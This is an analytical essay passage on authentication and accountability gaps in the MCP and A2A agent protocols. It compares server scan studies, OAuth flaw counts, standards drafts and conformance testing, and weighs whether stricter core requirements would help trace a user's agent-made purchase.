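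Researchers who scan MCP servers want stricter rules in the core. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, ask MCP to turn two recommendations into requirements, one to enforce PKCE, the one-time secret that protects a login, and one to limit the return addresses that a client may register. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, wants authentication to be on unless an operator deliberately switches it off. These proposals concern checking who is calling. They would not require a link to the originator, a report of what happened after a cancellation, or an audit record, so most of Ana's questions would remain open even if the core adopted them.

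Others want a separate layer for accountability. Kang and Diponegoro argue that MCP and A2A can carry a message such as "this decision needs a human", but that the receiving software can't interpret, validate or enforce it without shared rules. They would put those rules in a new layer above both protocols. Only two of their six requirements, human escalation and audit, are relevant to a single purchase. Blycha and colleagues would combine their registry of agents with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever an agent acts.

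### Whether implementers add what is optional

A requirement would change little if operators already added authentication wherever it mattered. To find out how common authentication is, Zhou and colleagues searched for signs of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index devices and services on the internet. They sent MCP's opening handshake to the 28,715 addresses they found and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. Two researchers then checked a random 100 of those by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

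| Authentication | Servers | Share | What it could tell the operator about a caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% | A network address |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | Which key, and so perhaps which customer |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | Usually an account and a client |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers in the first row and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. They don't report how many they examined, so readers can't calculate what share of the open servers held sensitive data. One open server was a company's internal customer database, which the operator had exposed by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. A login required by default would have helped that operator more than a recommendation did.

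Padilla combined eleven sources, including software registries and internet scans, in four rounds during July 2026. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, of which 380, or 91.8 percent, had no OAuth. His discussion calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is wrong, because the 380 include servers that use static tokens or API keys. His paper also has a narrower count from 21 July that is closer to the 40.55 percent:

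| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.55%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No credential of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

Padilla's servers were better protected on the second measure. He left out servers that rejected all his test messages, which are probably among the most likely to have proper authentication, so 91.8 percent is probably too high for MCP servers in general. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and neither gives a reliable estimate for all MCP servers.

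Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. That fits the finding that many open servers are experiments. It also makes investigation harder, because a server's logs may disappear with it. If Ana's ticket had passed through one of these 193 servers, investigators might have found no one to contact at its address.

A third figure has spread further than the evidence supports. Prakash motivates his identity protocol with a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which supposedly lacked authentication. According to Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, the security company Knostic ran the scan, found 1,862 servers and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without a login. The search looked for servers that answered a handshake without authentication, so it probably missed servers that required a login first. The scan is good evidence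 that at least 119 open servers existed, but it can't show what share of all servers were open. Goldberg also writes that all the servers his team discovered were insecure, so Prakash did not invent the claim.

These counts cover only MCP. Zhou and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether A2A has the same weaknesses. A2A agents declare their own authentication requirements, and none of the three scans measured how many declare any.

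The assumption that implementers add optional features is partly right. About 60 percent of the servers in the largest scan had some protection, although MCP doesn't require it. But nearly half of these used static keys, which at best identify a customer. A login doesn't guarantee a correct record either. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research by Huang and others, who found that MCP servers commonly store an authorization and reuse it for later calls, regardless of who makes them.

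Companies also have different incentives for security and accountability. An operator that leaves its database open may lose its own data, so it has a reason to add a login. If the travel company leaves out Ana's price limit when it calls the airline, Ana bears most of the loss, and a record of the limit would mainly help her win a dispute against the company. The voluntary adoption of logins is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would voluntarily provide such records.

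### Tools that have to work between strangers

The case for thin protocols depends on existing tools, which work well inside one organization. An administrator can make every system trust the same login server and send its traces to the same place. SPIFFE, a standard that gives programs identities within a company's infrastructure, is used in production at Uber, Stripe and Netflix, according to Prakash.

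Somebody has to arrange that trust between companies. If 50 travel companies and 200 airlines made separate agreements with each other, they would need up to 10,000. Prakash's main objection to OAuth is that every trust domain needs its own authorization server and can't verify another domain's tokens unless the two have set up a link beforehand. He promotes a competing design and overstates the gap. With MCP's client metadata documents, an airline can recognize software from a domain it has never dealt with, because both companies already rely on the domain name system and certificate authorities. No comparable third party vouches for what Ana told her assistant. Her bank comes closest, if she uses a scheme such as Verifiable Intent.

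Zhou and colleagues also tested how well operators had implemented OAuth. They could only automate this for servers that let unknown clients register themselves, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. After removing duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 that sat behind strict company controls, among others, they had 119 left. (These are not the 119 servers that Knostic checked.) Every one had at least one flaw. These were the most common:

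| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| A client can omit or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show where the user's approval will go | 72 |
| The server doesn't properly check the return address during a login | 28 |
| The server accepts a client that nobody has registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects the first login but not a second one at another service | 12 |

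The paper reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts by type add up to 335. The researchers selected servers that advertised the registration feature that caused the most common flaw. The other 1,310 OAuth servers did not advertise it, so the results do not show that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed. A flaw also does not mean that anyone broke into the server, and an attacker can exploit many of these flaws only if a user clicks on a misleading link.

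The 114 servers in the first row are still evidence against relying on existing tools. Self-registration lets a server deal with clients it doesn't know, and almost every server in this sample accepted whatever return address an unknown client gave. Of the 119 servers, 81 sent the user on from one company's login to another's, and 18 had a flaw in the connection between the two. Zhou and colleagues call such flaws coordination failures, because each company may have followed its own rules and the user could still be left unprotected.

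This makes the token from Ana's login weaker evidence that she approved the travel agent. If the airline's consent page was incomplete, like those on the 72 servers, a stranger might have obtained the token by misleading her, and the airline's records would look the same as if she had knowingly approved the agent.

OAuth implementations often had security gaps already when MCP adopted the standard. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Reusing an existing standard helps designers avoid introducing new flaws, but operators can still apply it carelessly.

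### What standards bodies have begun

The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, one of the tools MCP relies on, but considers the existing tools insufficient. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of its position, delegation through several agents and the narrowing of scopes remain unsolved, and there is no standard mechanism for agents that act across service boundaries.

In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST asked for comments in January 2026 on how to secure AI agents. In February, its cybersecurity center proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to AI agents. The National Security Agency published an information sheet on MCP in May.

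More of the drafting takes place at the IETF. In addition to the drafts on actor chains and transaction tokens, Prakash reviews four from early 2026:

| Draft | What it would add | Limit, according to Prakash |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | A model that combines OAuth with existing standards for identifying programs | The authorization section read "TODO Security" |
| WIMSE for agents | A credential that ties an agent's identity to its owner's | Covers two parties, not a longer chain |
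| Agentic JWT | Signed tokens with fields for agents | The holder can't narrow a token without creating a new one |
| SCIM for agents | A common way to manage agents' accounts | Doesn't cover what an agent may do at the moment it acts |

Prakash judges these drafts against the features of his own protocol, so it isn't surprising that they fall short. But the limits he lists match the gaps in Ana's chain. The second draft would help her most, since it would connect the travel agent to a company that could answer for it, though it wouldn't connect the agent to Ana.

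Standards work is further along for payments, where the FIDO Alliance has taken over AP2. This is probably because banks and merchants already lose money when nobody can prove what a customer approved. The losses from other actions, such as changing a booking or reading a file, are harder to see and more widely spread.

### Requirements on paper and in tests

Opponents of stricter rules fear that such rules would slow adoption, or that companies would comply only on paper. MCP has tightened its rules several times since 2025, which provides some evidence on both points.

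| Version | Rule that became stricter |
|---|---|
| 2025-06-18 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients must let users decline a server's question and review their answers, which had been a recommendation |
| 2026-07-28 | Servers may question a user only while processing a client's request, also a former recommendation |

According to the Model Context Protocol, clients using a future version will be expected to reject responses without `iss`, the value that identifies an authorization server. This advance notice gives server operators time to add the value before clients start rejecting their responses.

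MCP doesn't appear to have lost users over these changes. Knostic found 1,862 servers in 2025, and Padilla cites a count of about 21,000 from the scanning company Censys in May 2026, although the two counts used different methods. But two of the three rules apply to clients, and far fewer companies build clients than run servers. A rule that every server operator had to follow might meet more resistance. The maintainers have also loosened requirements, for example by making a client's name optional in July 2026.

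The software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to build MCP software give a better indication of how much work such a requirement would create. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* describes an audit of the official PHP SDK on 19 August 2026. The SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and 38 of the 40 failures concerned authorization. The maintainers had listed every authorization failure in advance and planned to fix them. Authorization is evidently the part of MCP that takes the most work, and a small project may put it off for a long time if nothing requires it.

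The tests come from a conformance suite that, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*, became available in January 2026. Carleton, in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, explains that it runs real libraries through scenarios such as an OAuth login and can simulate attacks. Since the July revision, a proposed change to the core specification can't become final until the suite has a matching scenario. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets out how the results affect a library's standing:

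| Tier | Share of applicable tests a library must pass |
|---|---|
| 1, fully supported | 100% |
| 2, committed to full support | 80% |
| 3, experimental | No minimum |

A library can lose its Tier 1 rating, the highest available, if any test fails for four weeks in a row. Tier 1 also covers optional capabilities, including elicitation. The specification lets a client leave elicitation out, but a library has to support it to reach Tier 1. The Python, TypeScript, Go and C# libraries had done so before the July revision, according to Model Context Protocol. The tier system puts more pressure on developers than a SHOULD does, without adding a requirement to the protocol.

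The test suite has gaps, some of them deliberate. Extensions don't count toward any tier, so a library can reach the top tier without supporting the Tasks extension, which lets a client learn the outcome of a cancellation. Formally disputed tests don't count until the dispute ends. A scenario can also leave out some requirements at first, because the proposal behind the rule (Model Context Protocol) lets maintainers add checks for them later.

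The suite's most serious limit is that it tests libraries, not the servers that companies run with them. A developer can use a library with a perfect score to put a server on the web that requires no login. MCP permits this, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out, and is designed on the assumption that most servers will run locally or inside a trusted network.

Requiring a safeguard does not ensure that developers implement it, as PKCE shows. Since March 2025, MCP has required clients to use PKCE and authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which expects servers to enforce PKCE in nearly all cases. Yet 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested let a client omit or weaken it. A clearer MUST for servers might help developers who misread the rule, but probably not those who never read it. Zhou and colleagues blame the speed of change, since MCP went from no authentication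 rules to a full OAuth framework in about a year and many developers built only what they needed to connect. Regular scans of public servers would probably find more of these flaws than another MUST would prevent.

Tests would also suit some accountability requirements much better than others:

| Possible requirement | What a test could establish |
|---|---|
| A server on the web refuses tool calls without a credential | Whether it does, with a single call |
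| A client names itself in every request | Whether there is a name, but not whether it is true |
| A server reports which steps finished before a cancellation | Whether the software reports correctly on a dummy booking, but not whether a company is honest about a real one |
| An agent passes on the user's price limit unchanged | Very little while the limit is free text |
| A company keeps its records for a year | Nothing, because somebody would have to inspect the company |

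The fear of paper compliance is therefore justified for the last two rows and much less so for the first.

### Whether optional extensions converge

If the core protocols stay minimal, companies still have to agree on extensions. Kang and Diponegoro divide the gaps they found into extensible ones, which developers could fill using a protocol's own extension mechanism, and structural ones, which need a new layer. They consider A2A's gaps extensible in theory, because an A2A extension can add data, requirements, operations and task states. But they write of governance extensions that "No one has done so", and A2A had been public for 14 months when they assessed it in June 2026. They find MCP harder to extend because agents that make decisions together would each have to act as both client and server, and because MCP doesn't keep a lasting record of a group.

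They nevertheless expect the gap to narrow considerably within 6 to 12 months. They base this on ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, which added reputation records about six months after researchers pointed out the omission. This is thin support for the forecast because it is a single case and involves a different community of developers.

Accountability for a purchase is a simpler matter than collective decision-making, and the same division gives a more favorable result:

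| What Ana's chain lacks | Type of gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to her task that stays the same at every company | Extensible | Fits into the metadata of both protocols |
| An account of what happened after a cancellation | Extensible | Needs a few agreed fields in a reply or a task |
| Her limits in a form that software can check | Extensible, with effort | Each industry has to agree on its own fields |
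| Proof that a company hasn't changed its log | Structural | An outsider has to hold part of the evidence |
| A way to withdraw permission from every company at once | Structural | All the companies have to listen to the same party |

The case for a separate layer is therefore good for the last two rows. But companies could decline to join such a layer, just as they can decline to adopt an optional clause. Blycha and colleagues' proposed registry would help Ana only if the airline refused unregistered agents or a government made registration compulsory. They list participants outside their framework as one of its limits, and empirical validation as an open question.

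Whether developers agree on an extension seems to depend on who benefits from it. Several developers of MCP software had adopted the same names for trace context before the specification fixed them. They could copy an existing web standard, and each benefited immediately because traces help a company find faults in its own systems. By contrast, the assistant's operator has to create a reference to Ana's task, and nobody gains by going first because the reference has no value unless the travel company passes it on and the airline stores it. The Secure Passport extension to A2A, which would let a calling agent identify itself, has remained sample code.

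As a compromise, MCP could reserve a name for a task reference without requiring anyone to use it, as it does for trace context. This would add almost no work for developers, and companies that wanted to use the reference could do so without a private agreement.

A2A offers a stronger option, because an agent can mark an extension as required in its Agent Card. A large travel company could require every assistant to sign its requests and include a task reference, and assistants would have to comply to do business with it. An insurer or a card network could make the same demand of the travel company. This pressure doesn't depend on the maintainers, but somebody must first define the extension, and for now each company would have to write its own.

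### A requirement for actions that cost money

A rule requiring every server to identify its users would be hard to defend. A server that only provides a train timetable doesn't need to identify them, and the privacy objection is a reason not to require it. A program on Ana's own laptop can rely on the laptop's login. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests, and a compulsory login would have burdened their developers for little benefit.

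The case for requiring accountability is much stronger for web servers whose tools spend money or change somebody's account. MCP already has one rule that depends on what a server does: servers must not use elicitation forms to ask for payment credentials. The maintainers could extend this approach by requiring such servers to refuse calls without a credential, store any task reference they receive, and report accurately whether a canceled action went ahead anyway. A conformance test with a dummy shop could check whether a library meets all three requirements, and a scan could check the first on live servers.

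Somebody would have to decide which tools fall under the rule, and the developers of borderline tools would argue about it. A dishonest company could still lie about a cancellation. The rule would do nothing about Ana's price limit, which stays in free text until the travel industry agrees on fields for it. But it would apply to the call that bought her ticket and not to the fare search before it.
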